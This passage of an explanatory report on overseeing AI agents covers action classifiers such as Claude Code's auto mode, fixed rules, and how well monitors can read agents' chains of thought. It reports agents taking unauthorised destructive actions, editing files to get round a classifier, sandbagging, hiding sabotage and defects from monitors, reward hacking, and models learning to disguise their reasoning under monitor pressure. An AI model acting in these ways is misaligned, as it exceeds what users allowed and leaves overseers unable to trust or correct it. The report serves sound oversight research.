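The second stage reviews only the actions that the first has blocked, so it can remove false alarms and add misses, but it cannot add false alarms or catch what the first stage missed. It cleared about 95% of the false alarms but also released about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage had caught.

The 17% corresponds to 9 misses among 52 actions, and with so few cases the 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The 6.6% does not match any whole number of cases out of 52, so it may be an average over several attempts. Anthropic has so few cases because each required an agent to try something dangerous in a real session and someone to record it. The set also leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which the classifier may find harder or easier to catch.

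In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed change awaiting review, and the classifier accepted this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. In other cases the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as covering the new one. A retailer would have the same problem if a manager wrote "please sort out this complaint" and the agent added a £50 goodwill payment, which the message doesn't authorise.

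Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the prompt but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Under its current rules for consent, "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, while "force-push this branch" does. An approval has to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, and it normally covers one action. But the March prompt already contained a rule of this kind, and the classifier still missed 17% of the actions, so stricter wording does not guarantee that the model will apply the rule.

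Users can also set limits in conversation, for example by telling the agent not to publish anything until they have reviewed it. The classifier then blocks publication, even if the agent believes the review has taken place. But the limit exists only as a message, so it may be lost in a long session if the software drops that message when shortening the transcript.

### What a block means when danger is rare

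How often a block is justified depends on how many actions are dangerous, as well as on the error rates for each action. Suppose that 20 out of 10,000 actions are dangerous and that Anthropic's rates apply. The two stages together would block about 17 of the dangerous actions and 0.4% of the 9,980 harmless ones, which is about 40 false alarms. Fewer than a third of the roughly 57 blocks would therefore stop a dangerous action.

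If *b* is the share of actions that are dangerous, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

share of blocks that are justified = *b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*].

With 100 dangerous actions in 10,000, the share is about 68%. With a single one, it is about 2%.

In the same example, the first stage alone would catch about 19 of the 20 dangerous actions but raise about 850 false alarms. Adding the second stage removes about 810 of these but lets through roughly two more dangerous actions, or one for every 390 false alarms avoided. That tradeoff is good if the typical dangerous action deletes a folder that takes ten minutes to rebuild, but poor if it wipes a customer database. Even then, a person who had to deal with 850 false alarms might well approve the dangerous action too.

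Because dangerous actions are rare, some evidence of a classifier's success is also hard to interpret. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and presents this as a sign that the classifier is useful. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. Gusto's blocks could therefore all have been false alarms, though one engineer there says the blocks he encountered made sense.

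### What happens after a block

The run continues after a block. The agent receives the refusal as if it were the result of the tool call, with the reason and an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. Anthropic calls this deny-and-continue. In most sessions the reason is now just the name of the rule the action broke, such as "Data Exfiltration".

This interferes very little with the agent's reasoning. The agent learns that it may not take one particular action, and it still writes its whole response itself. It also chooses the replacement action, which the supervisor had to supply in *ReplayRCA*. This makes sense because the agent knows more about the task than the classifier does. Sometimes the right replacement is to ask the user a question. For example, when an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, the agent tried to publish the same report on a public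 code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt, and the user decided what to do next.

Anthropic says that after a false alarm, the agent usually retries once and finds another path. If so, the disruption rate is much lower than the rate at which the classifier blocks harmless actions. But *How we built Claude Code auto mode* does not report how many blocked runs succeeded, and experiments by Vasudev and colleagues showed that some agents react badly to interruptions. A block at least concerns a specific action, unlike a general warning that the run will probably fail.

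After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code prompts the user. If the user approves the pending action, auto mode resumes. In March, runs with no user present ended at this point. In current versions, the agent in such a run keeps working, but the blocked action does not run.

Random false alarms rarely trigger either of the two limits. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 harmless actions to produce twenty false alarms, and the chance of three in a row would be about one in 16 million if the errors were independent. Repeated blocks therefore suggest a persistent cause. According to Anthropic, the classifier usually lacks some fact about the user's systems, such as which servers belong to the company. The agent may also keep trying to do something the user would not want. In either case, a person can settle the matter quickly.

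The limit of three gives an overeager agent several attempts. If the classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions and each attempt is independent, the chance that one gets through before the third block is 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. If the classifier classifies every version of the action the same way, the chance stays at 17%. The true figure probably lies between the two and also depends on whether the agent obeys the instruction not to work around the block.

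### Fixed rules and a model's judgement

The water-tank shield needed no judgement, because a programmer had stated in advance what must never happen. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) applies the same idea to language model agents, using a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. The rule is triggered by any bank transfer, checks whether the recipient is outside the family and, if so, asks the user to confirm. A transfer to the user's son Bob goes ahead, but one to a new colleague called Bob waits for confirmation. Other rules stop the run, carry out a preset action, or show the model which rule it would have broken and let it plan again.

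Such rules add only milliseconds of delay, and persuasive text cannot change their results. They can also catch errors like the £80 refund, which a classifier would probably allow if it could not see the order record.

Wang and colleagues report that their rules stopped over 90% of unsafe runs by a coding agent. The agent ran code in 422 test cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. The share is 91% if we exclude two categories in which the agent ran code but never took the risky action. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and let 58 through as harmless, so some of the flags were false alarms. In a simulated household, the rules prevented every hazardous task, but success on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. Unless chance explains part of that drop, the rules disrupted at least 7% of the safe tasks the agent would otherwise have completed.

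The researchers wrote the rules by hand from descriptions of the risks they then tested. The results therefore show that the language can express known risks, but provide little evidence about unforeseen ones. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model caught 87.26% of risky code in cases the model had not seen, but prevented violations in only five of eight driving scenarios.

Many of the rules that people want do not fit this form. In *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, Yan (2026) collected 481 public CLAUDE.md files and compared their security rules with Claude Code's built-in controls, excluding controls that rely on a model's judgement. Only about 4–16% of the rules had a matching control, depending on how exact the match had to be. The software can enforce "Never run npm publish" by blocking the command, but no control matches "Never put customer secrets in logs", because something must first decide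 what counts as a secret. The two instructions look alike in the file, and a developer gets no sign that the software will enforce only the first and leave the second to a model. The percentages apply only to the security rules that Yan's method found, about two-thirds of those in the files. Fixed rules could also enforce a larger share, since a team could write its own program to search for passwords, for instance.

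Fixed rules can also be too literal. Anthropic warns that a rule for commands beginning with "git push" does not match the same command when an option comes between the two words. A classifier that considers the effect of a command should not have this problem.

Claude Code combines the two methods and applies the fixed rules first. If a rule forbids a command outright, the classifier never considers it, and nothing the user writes later can change the outcome. The classifier also has its own prohibitions, and a specific request from the user can lift only some of them. Even the strictest are written in ordinary prose, so a model still has to recognise that an action falls under them. Anthropic therefore recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never run. Vorwerck describes how engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, forbid the most dangerous deletion commands this way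 and leave the rest to the classifier.

The retailer could divide the work similarly. A fixed rule would compare each refund with the price paid, and a classifier would judge whether a manager's message authorises a goodwill payment.

### How far to trust the figures

Most of these error rates come from Anthropic, which sells the product. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that a classifier is safer than asking people to approve actions all day, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims.

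Anthropic replies that it did not rely only on its own tests. In an outside vendor's study of 1,053 paid testers, auto mode blocked far more dangerous commands than the testers did. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate in red-teaming by Apollo Research, an outside company, fell from 12% to 7%. These checks are useful, although Anthropic arranged them and published the results.

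Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users mostly chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in their work or habits. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm occurs in general.

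Auto mode did much worse in a test conducted without Anthropic's involvement. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 software maintenance requests in which the user's aim was clear but the target, reach or risk of the action was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous ones. More than a third of the actions never reached the classifier because they were edits to project files. Of the 160 actions it did judge, the classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

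Ji and colleagues do not think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because their requests were deliberately ambiguous and Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work. Their requests did, however, focus on what the classifier does worst, which is deciding how much a vague instruction permits. The team ran the test by early April 2026, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier's model and rules, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

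The finding about project files may hold true for longer. When the agent lacked the command it expected to use, it often edited a file to get the same effect, and ordinary edits inside the project still skip the classifier. A refund agent could unintentionally get around a good rule the same way. If its changes to order records aren't checked, it might wrongly correct the price paid to £80, and the rule would then approve the £80 refund.

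Even a low miss rate may be too high when an action is irreversible. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who already reviews every action carefully, and it still advises people to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. One cloud engineer at Gusto turns off auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and verifies each tool call by hand.

Willison prefers to limit what the agent can reach, so that an action the classifier misses can do less damage. In the earlier illustration, about three dangerous actions out of 10,000 got past the classifier. If all three were refunds and the payment tool capped each refund at £200, they could cost the retailer at most £600, whereas a single uncapped refund could cost more.

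## Reading the agent's written reasoning

Suppose the refund agent receives a claim for a broken lamp and proposes to return the customer's £60. The amount matches the order record and the policy covers damage, so a fixed rule and a classifier would both let the payment through. But the agent has written in its chain of thought that the customer's photo won't load, and that it will treat the damage as confirmed because the customer seems honest. The retailer requires the agent to look at the photo, and only an overseer who reads the reasoning learns before the money is sent that the agent skipped this step.

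### What shows in the reasoning and what shows in the actions

Besides planned shortcuts, a chain of thought can reveal that the agent has misread an instruction, or what it intended by an action that looks innocent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released that September, uses sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly at a task, to show why knowing intent is useful. An overseer who sees only the actions can hardly tell a sandbagging model from one that lacks the ability. However, OpenAI's tests indicate that a monitor can usually recognise many highly destructive actions without seeing the agent's reasoning.

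Written reasoning also helps people work out afterwards what went wrong. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research led an outside investigation after a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. He wrote that the investigation would have been much harder without reasoning transcripts, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026).

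Some errors don't appear in the written reasoning. The refund agent may correctly calculate a £65 refund and then enter 650 in the tool call. It may also favour certain customers without mentioning it, just as the models in the medical-diagnosis experiment did not mention the influence of a patient's sex. The table sorts some possible errors by which kind of oversight would detect them.

| The refund agent's error | Checking the action | Reading the reasoning |
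|---|---|---|
| Works out £65 but enters £650 | Visible | Not visible |
| Takes the list price for the price paid | Visible if the overseer has the receipt | Visible if the agent writes where it got the figure |
| Counts the 30 days from the wrong date | Visible only to someone who redoes the sum | Visible if the agent writes out the dates |
| Assumes damage without opening the photo | The missing step may show, but not the reason for it | Usually visible, and before the payment |
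| Favours customers who mention a loyalty card | Visible only in statistics over many runs | Often not visible |

### Three kinds of test and one score

Several entries in the right-hand column depend on what the agent writes, so the value of reading it has to be measured. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which summarises the paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, describes 13 evaluations for this purpose. It defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. Monitorability therefore depends on both the agent, which may leave out what matters, and the monitor, which may misunderstand what it reads.

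The evaluations come in three kinds:

- An intervention test changes something in the agent's input and asks the monitor whether the change influenced the result. For example, researchers add a hint to a question and see whether the monitor can find the hint's influence in the reasoning.
- A process test uses a problem with few valid solutions, such as a mathematical problem that only certain theorems can solve. Experts list the solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
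- An outcome-property test concerns something that researchers can verify in the output, such as whether a coding agent cheated to pass its tests. The monitor has to predict this from what it sees.

None of these requires the agent to write down everything it computes. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor that can multiply small numbers can still follow the working. Similarly, the refund agent doesn't need to write out the subtraction of £15 from £80 if it mentions the voucher.

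OpenAI scores monitors with a measure known as g-mean², which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) writes as a simple product:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate.

The true positive rate is the share of runs the monitor flags among those that have the property, and the true negative rate is the share it doesn't flag among those that lack it. Suppose the refund agent skips the photo in 20 of 100 runs, and a monitor flags 16 of those and 8 of the other 80. Its score is the product of the two rates, 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every run scores 1 × 0 = 0. One that flags nothing also scores 0, although it is right about 80 of the 100 runs. A monitor that flags half the runs at random scores 0.25.

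The score doesn't account for how common the problem is, which matters here as much as it did for auto mode's blocks. If the agent skipped the photo in only one run in 100, the same monitor would still score 0.72, but fewer than 8% of its flags would be justified.

OpenAI compared monitors that saw only the chain of thought, only the actions and final output, or everything. In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions and outputs. Later tests for the Astra system card with a newer monitor showed the same advantage, whether or not the monitor also saw the actions. Giving the monitor more time to think also helped, and helped more when it could read the chain of thought.

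Anthropic's classifier did worse on overeager actions when it could read the agent's prose, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the results above. Anthropic restored the prose and the tool results at the same time, so the tool results may have caused some of the decline. The classifier also has a different task, which is to judge whether the user authorised an action such as a deletion. That depends on what the user wrote, and the agent's opinion can only mislead. When the task is to work out why an agent did something, its reasoning is often the best evidence.

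### What the scores leave out

Of the three kinds of test, only the outcome-property tests directly measure whether a monitor catches bad behaviour. An intervention test measures how well a model reports the influences on its answer, and a process test measures how fully it writes out its steps. Both are useful, but a retailer whose agent explains itself very well on mathematical problems might still not know whether a monitor would catch a bad refund. Process tests also provide little information about false alarms, because every correct solution must have used one of the listed methods, which leaves no clear set of negative cases. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) scores these tests only on sensitivity (the true positive rate).

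Outcome-property tests can mislabel runs. In one such test, researchers give the agent a coding task meant to be impossible to complete honestly, because it demands a program far shorter or faster than a reference solution, and they count any run that passes as cheating. A strong model sometimes finds an honest solution anyway, and a monitor that correctly reports no cheating is then marked wrong. At other times the limit is so absurd that the model takes it for a typo and openly changes it, and it is unclear whether that counts as cheating.

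In intervention tests, nobody can label the individual runs. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) explains that an intervention caused an outcome only if the outcome would not have occurred without it, and researchers never observe the same run both with and without the intervention. In the earlier loyalty-card example, at least 10 of every 50 approvals depended on the card, but no one knows which ones. A monitor therefore gets full marks for sensitivity if it flags at least 10 of the 50, even if it flags the wrong ones.

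The same score penalises a model for not mentioning an influence on its answer, even when it could have answered the question without writing anything. Bürger and colleagues propose a second version that penalises this omission only when the model needs the chain of thought to reach its answer. Their medical results showed that models can fail this easier test too.

Noise is another problem, which OpenAI has partly corrected. For each question, the researchers sample 30 answers with the hint and 30 without it. The original method kept every question on which the hinted answer appeared more often with the hint. But if a hint has no effect, chance will make it look effective about half the time, and the monitor is then penalized for failing to find an influence that never existed.

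Guan and colleagues use 60% of the samples (18 on each side) to decide whether the effect is real, and keep the question only if the difference exceeds 1.96 times its standard error. They calculate the score from the remaining 12 on each side. If they reused the first samples, a question that passed partly by luck would have its score affected by the same luck. If fewer than 10% of the questions pass, they do not report a result.

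The correction changed at least one conclusion. Late in a training run, the model had nearly stopped responding to the prompt to sandbag, so the monitorability score in that test was measuring noise. Monitorability had seemed to fall, which might have meant that the model was learning to hide its reasoning. Under the new rule, OpenAI would not report those later results.

But the stricter filter also narrows what the score covers. With 18 samples on each side, an outcome that occurs about half the time has to shift by about 30 percentage points to pass. The filter would usually exclude a ten-point effect like the loyalty card's, even though a retailer would want to know about it. And because each model responds to different hints, two models' scores may come from different sets of questions.

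### Longer reasoning, larger models and the monitorability tax

Despite those limits, the broad patterns in the December 2025 results are informative. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor, presumably because they wrote down more of the relevant reasoning. Monitorability was very low on a test of sycophancy, which checked whether models adjusted their judgements to please the user.

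OpenAI also tracked monitorability during two of its large reinforcement learning runs. It rose in the early steps and then changed little. Two runs are a small sample, and OpenAI warned that training on a much larger scale might have a different effect.

To study size, the researchers trained a family of models whose initial training compute varied about a hundredfold. A larger model does more computation for each word it writes, so it can do more of the work in its activations. At the same level of capability, a smaller model that reasoned for longer was often easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly. Choosing the smaller model usually means spending more compute to run it, and may mean accepting slightly lower capability. OpenAI calls this price the monitorability tax. (It applies the term to the extra compute in one place and to the lost capability in another.)

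The retailer could limit such a tax to large or disputed refunds by giving those to a smaller model that writes more reasoning, and giving routine refunds to a large model that writes little. It would need to test this on its own requests, because OpenAI trained each model only once, measured capability on mathematics, science and coding, and did not count the extra time customers might spend waiting.

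Asking the agent about a finished piece of work takes fewer resources. OpenAI found that follow-up questions, such as whether the model had used a hint in a meaningful way, improved monitorability, especially when the original reasoning was short. Most of the benefit came from the reasoning the model wrote before answering these questions, and the answers alone revealed less. A retailer could ask a copy of the run, so that the question never enters the working agent's context.

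### How far models can control what they write

A monitor can rely less on an agent's reasoning if the agent can shape it for a reader. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported a study of this ability, which the researchers call controllability. They gave 13 models ordinary problems along with instructions about the reasoning, such as writing it entirely in lower case or avoiding a certain word, and counted how often each model complied.

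Frontier models of the time followed instructions about their reasoning in only 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* also reports 36.1% for an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and says the models followed such instructions much more often in their final answers (37.8–69.3%). Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised compliance by at most four percentage points. Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, but longer reasoning reduced that control, and in one model reinforcement learning cut it by more than a factor of ten.

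OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at that point, but said it did not know why control was low or whether it would stay low. Measuring controllability also does not replace testing monitors directly. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared controllability with monitorability across 12 models and found that the relationship depended on the instruction and the monitoring test used.

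### GPT-6 Astra

Six months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to write down incriminating information. For chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it followed instructions about its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking.

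The March finding about training did not hold for Astra either, because its control increased during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is still investigating the cause. It is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning by grading it during training, and quite confident that architecture does not explain the change. Fortune (2026) reports, however, that Astra uses a looped design, which repeats some computation internally. Inc. Russia describes a later OpenAI study that lists architecture among the causes of the wider loss of transparency from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, along with training methods, growing capability and efforts to save compute.

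Growing capability is probably an important reason that models leave things out of their written reasoning. When OpenAI prevented Astra from reasoning in writing, Astra could still do many more tasks than earlier models. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the tasks it can complete this way may be about ten times as long as before. A model will often leave out what it doesn't need to write down, without intending to conceal it.

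This fits the results under ordinary conditions, where nobody asked the model to hide anything. Most of the drop in monitorability came from shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol with chains of thought of the same, greater length, most of the gap closed, but it remained in two tests. In one of them, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers to health questions, but its reasoning contained a justification that looked independent of the patient.

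A monitor that saw only actions did better with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the gain was real, because Astra's final answers acknowledged certain influences more often. The gain was less reassuring in one test, where both models leaked the same confidential figures and Astra scored as more monitorable because it hid them less well. A monitor that saw both reasoning and actions generally did worse with Astra than with its predecessor.

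OpenAI also instructed the models to commit sabotage and hide it. Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading monitors that read only the reasoning. Monitors that could see Astra's actions did far better, and a sensitive monitor designed for the test, which had access to everything, caught almost all of the sabotage. OpenAI's everyday monitoring system was less reliable and sometimes failed to raise its most urgent alert. In a separate evaluation, telling Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning could lead it to write less.

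OpenAI's main reassurance is that Astra misbehaves less. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, its monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. However, a model that is harder to monitor might receive fewer flags for the same behaviour. Assuming few false alarms, this would explain the whole difference only if the share of serious misbehaviour the monitor caught was less than half as large for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. That seems like a large drop, but a smaller one could explain part of the improvement.

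The decline seems to have continued. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's statement that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, is better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. He expects such monitoring to lose most of its value where it matters, though he accepts that monitors with access to both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage. The OpenAI study that Inc. Russia describes is a little more encouraging, because in some of its tests models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors.

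An agent that writes too little is a greater risk to a retailer than one that deliberately evades the monitor. If the agent's chain of thought before an £800 refund is empty, the monitor has nothing to flag, so the absence of a flag should not count as approval. The harness could instead send any large payment with little or no written reasoning for a fuller check of the receipt, the photo and the policy.

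### From a suspicious thought to a closer look

When there is enough reasoning to read, much of it concerns actions the agent will not take. The refund agent might write that it could close a request quickly by refunding the full £80, then add that the voucher has to be deducted, and pay £65. A monitor that flags the first half of that reasoning is flagging a plan the agent rejected. The agent has made no error, and interrupting it could disrupt a correct run.

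On the supposedly impossible coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor falsely flagged some of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs because the reasoning contained suspicious tricks, including some that the model had used temporarily or reversed. Conversely, a model that considers a rule may still break it. The AI Security Institute ran simulated cybersecurity exercises with Astra. In a set of runs chosen as likely to go wrong, Astra considered the permitted scope every time but still often attacked targets outside it.

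When the agent writes a suspicious thought, the monitor can flag the run without interrupting the agent. A supervisor then looks more closely at the next action that could carry out the plan in that thought. The flag doesn't change the agent's context, so it cannot disrupt the run.

An illustrative calculation shows what the retailer might gain. Suppose the agent writes about a certain shortcut in 40 of 1,000 runs but takes it in only 10, and that taking it makes the run fail. As in the earlier example, an interruption rescues half of the failing runs it reaches, spoils a tenth of the good ones and costs 0.02, where a rescued run is worth 1 and a spoilt run costs 1. Interrupting all 40 runs gives a net benefit of

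10 × 0.5 − 30 × 0.1 − 40 × 0.02 = 1.2.

Now suppose a supervisor waits and examines the payment in each of the 40 runs, at the same cost of 0.02 including any correction. If they recognise 8 of the 10 wrong payments, leave the good ones alone and rescue half of those they stop, the benefit is

8 × 0.5 − 40 × 0.02 = 3.2.

Interrupting the agent when the thought appears in its reasoning is better than doing nothing, but waiting is better still, because the supervisor can then see which plan the agent chose. Waiting is better as long as the supervisor recognises more than 4 of the 10 wrong payments. Below that, interrupting early is better.

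The case for earlier intervention is therefore strongest when the action will not look wrong. The £60 lamp refund is an example, because the amount is correct and only the check is missing. A plan can also consist of steps that are each harmless alone, such as exporting a customer list, compressing it and attaching it to an email. An overseer who waits for an obviously bad action may wait until the last step, or miss it if the agent acts too quickly for them to respond.

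If the agent wrongly writes that the customer paid £80, it is treating the figure as a fact rather than an option it may reject, and every later step may build on the mistake. Correcting the belief early could save an hour of wasted work on a complicated claim. The agent might still notice the error itself, as agents did with about half of the errors in *When to Intervene?*, so the case for intervening is stronger when more work depends on the belief.

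The response can therefore depend on how serious the finding is. OpenAI's internal system ranks what it finds, pages the security team about the most urgent cases and flags the rest less urgently. A retailer could stop the agent if it writes that it intends to send customer data to an outsider, and let it continue if it only mentions a quicker way to close a request. In the lamp example, the harness could act on what the monitor read by holding the payment until the agent has opened the photo, without editing the agent's reasoning.

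## What happens when the reasoning itself is corrected

After the claim for the broken lamp, the retailer may want to do more than hold the payment. The harness could insert a reminder into the agent's chain of thought the next time a photo fails to load, which would affect only that run. Or the retailer could train the agent to stop writing that a customer seems honest and moving on, which would affect every later run. Both methods change the text that the monitor relies on, and the agent's reasoning may look better while its behavior stays the same.

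### Penalising suspect thoughts

Developers who train reasoning models by reinforcement learning usually base the reward on the final result and ignore the chain of thought. Korbak and colleagues explain that training then shapes the reasoning only through its contribution to a good result, so the reasoning may reveal things that training discourages in the result itself, such as an intention to cheat.

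A penalty on suspect thoughts changes these incentives. Suppose the refund agent earns 1 point for settling a claim and loses 0.5 points if a monitor flags its reasoning. The agent settles 80% of claims if it insists on seeing the photo, and all of them if it doesn't.

| What the agent does | Reward without the penalty | Reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the photo | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Skips the photo and writes that it is doing so | 1.0 | 0.5 |
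| Skips the photo and doesn't mention it | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Without the penalty, the agent gains nothing by keeping quiet about the shortcut. With the penalty, taking the shortcut silently becomes the best option and taking it openly becomes the worst. A larger penalty doesn't help, because an agent that takes the shortcut silently never incurs it. Training might still lead the agent to open the photo if it never happens to try the shortcut silently, since reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that occurs.

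Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI drew attention to this problem in March 2025, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) cites that work as showing that a model trained against a monitor of its reasoning can keep misbehaving while the misbehaviour becomes harder to see in what it writes.

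Anwar and colleagues produced the same effect on purpose. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 782 short programming problems, rewarding it for passing the tests it could see and for evading a monitor that read its chain of thought. They then gave it 192 new problems, with four attempts at each. In 86.3% of the attempts the model hacked the task, meaning that its code passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. The monitor flagged 9 of those 663 hacks (1.4%) and 3 of the 105 other attempts (2.9%), so a flag was no longer evidence of cheating.

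The researchers had trained three such models and picked the one that hacked most, so the result shows that a penalty can produce concealment on this scale, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

A model can also learn to conceal its reasoning without any penalty. Anwar and colleagues repeated an experiment by Haskins and colleagues in which GPT-OSS-120B, the open model from *Lie to Me*, acted as a customer-support agent. They first trained it on invented documents to hide product defects, then on documents describing a monitor that read its reasoning and a threat to shut the model down if the monitor found signs of concealment. None of the documents contained an example of disguised reasoning. After the training, the model denied the defect in 55.6% of the attempts where a product had one, up from 0.7% before, and a monitor recognised only 39.5% of the denials as deceptive. A retailer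 that fine-tunes its agent on company documents might therefore want to leave out any that describe how it monitors the agent.

### Rewarding correct steps

An older paper, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), makes a more favourable case for judging a model's reasoning. It compares two ways of training a reward model, which scores another model's work. In outcome supervision, the reward model learns from whether the final answer was right, while in process supervision it learns from a label on each step of the reasoning.

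Lightman and colleagues had people label 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to mathematical problems as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake in each solution. A reward model trained on these labels estimated the probability that each step was correct, and multiplied the probabilities to score the whole solution. A model derived from GPT-4 then wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each test problem, and the researchers kept the one with the highest score. With this process supervision, the chosen solution was right for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to each, process supervision was right on 72.9%, outcome supervision on 63.8% and a majority vote on 61.3%.

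These reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, which makes the comparison unfair. In smaller experiments that used the same solutions for both methods, process supervision still won clearly. (Earlier work by Uesato and colleagues had found little difference on easier, grade-school problems.)

Process supervision helps because a right answer can come from wrong reasoning. The refund agent might arrive at the correct refund of £65 for the headphones by mistaking the £15 voucher for a delivery charge that the retailer doesn't refund. A reviewer who labels only the outcome would miss this mistake, but one who labels each step would catch it before it led to a wrong amount on another order.

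In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues used the reward model to choose among finished solutions and deliberately did not use it to train the model that wrote them, even though the paper is sometimes cited as a reason to reward good reasoning during training. Like the best-of-two selection that Vasudev and colleagues examined, this method does not train the writing model to produce whatever scores well.

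Even when developers do train on step labels, rewarding correct steps differs from penalising suspect thoughts. An agent that leaves out a step in a calculation has to do the same sum in its activations, and on a hard enough problem it will fail. But it can leave out the sentence about treating the damage as confirmed and still pay the refund just as easily. A reader can also check a step against the problem, whereas a suspect thought is only a hint of what the agent will do next.

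This difference shrinks when the judge is a fallible model. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on such a judge's scores can exploit the judge's quirks without reasoning any better. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that existing step judges usually fail to generalise to mathematics harder than the standard test sets. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that, with agents, it is also often unclear whether a single action was right, so trainers have to estimate this from how the run turned out. That paper proposes having a program check steps wherever possible. For the refund agent, a program could verify the step "the customer paid £65" but not "the customer seems honest", which is the step the retailer is worried about.

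Korbak and colleagues do not rule out supervising the reasoning. They think some forms of supervision could plausibly make models considerably safer, though this is far from clear, and they accept that a developer might reasonably give up a little monitorability for a large gain in safety. But they also warn that training for seemingly harmless goals, such as briefer reasoning or a particular style, could reduce monitorability.

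### Inserting text during a run

An overseer who edits the reasoning during a run avoids the problems of training. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) studied this more systematically than the early *ReAct* demonstration, in which a person deleted a false thought. As the model writes its reasoning, the harness checks the latest words for a trigger, such as the opening of the reasoning or the word "wait". When it finds one, it adds a sentence and the model continues from there. If a user asks for an itinerary without commas, the added sentence is "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas."

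The researchers tested this on several open reasoning models. On 500 prompts with constraints that a program could check, the insertion raised the share of fully compliant answers by 3.0 to 6.7 percentage points. In a second test, the material the model had to work on contained an irrelevant instruction, as a customer's complaint might contain the words "approve this immediately". A model with 32 billion parameters ignored the planted instruction 34.8% of the time on its own and 50.2% of the time with an inserted sentence. When the prompt already contained a reminder, the insertion raised the rate from 46.2% to 66.4%. Performance on the main task hardly changed.

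The effect on unsafe requests was larger. The models derived from DeepSeek R1 had refused fewer than 20% of them. When the harness began the reasoning with a sentence in which the model described itself as helpful, respectful and honest, the refusal rate rose by more than 40 percentage points.

*Thinking Intervention* attributes these gains to attention, which determines how strongly each earlier token influences the next. While reasoning, the models attended mostly to their own reasoning and much less to the prompt, so a sentence inserted there had more influence than the same sentence in the instructions. The same presumably holds for mistaken sentences, so a supervisor who wrongly inserts "the customer paid £80" into the reasoning could do more damage than one who writes it in a message.

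The experiments also revealed some costs:

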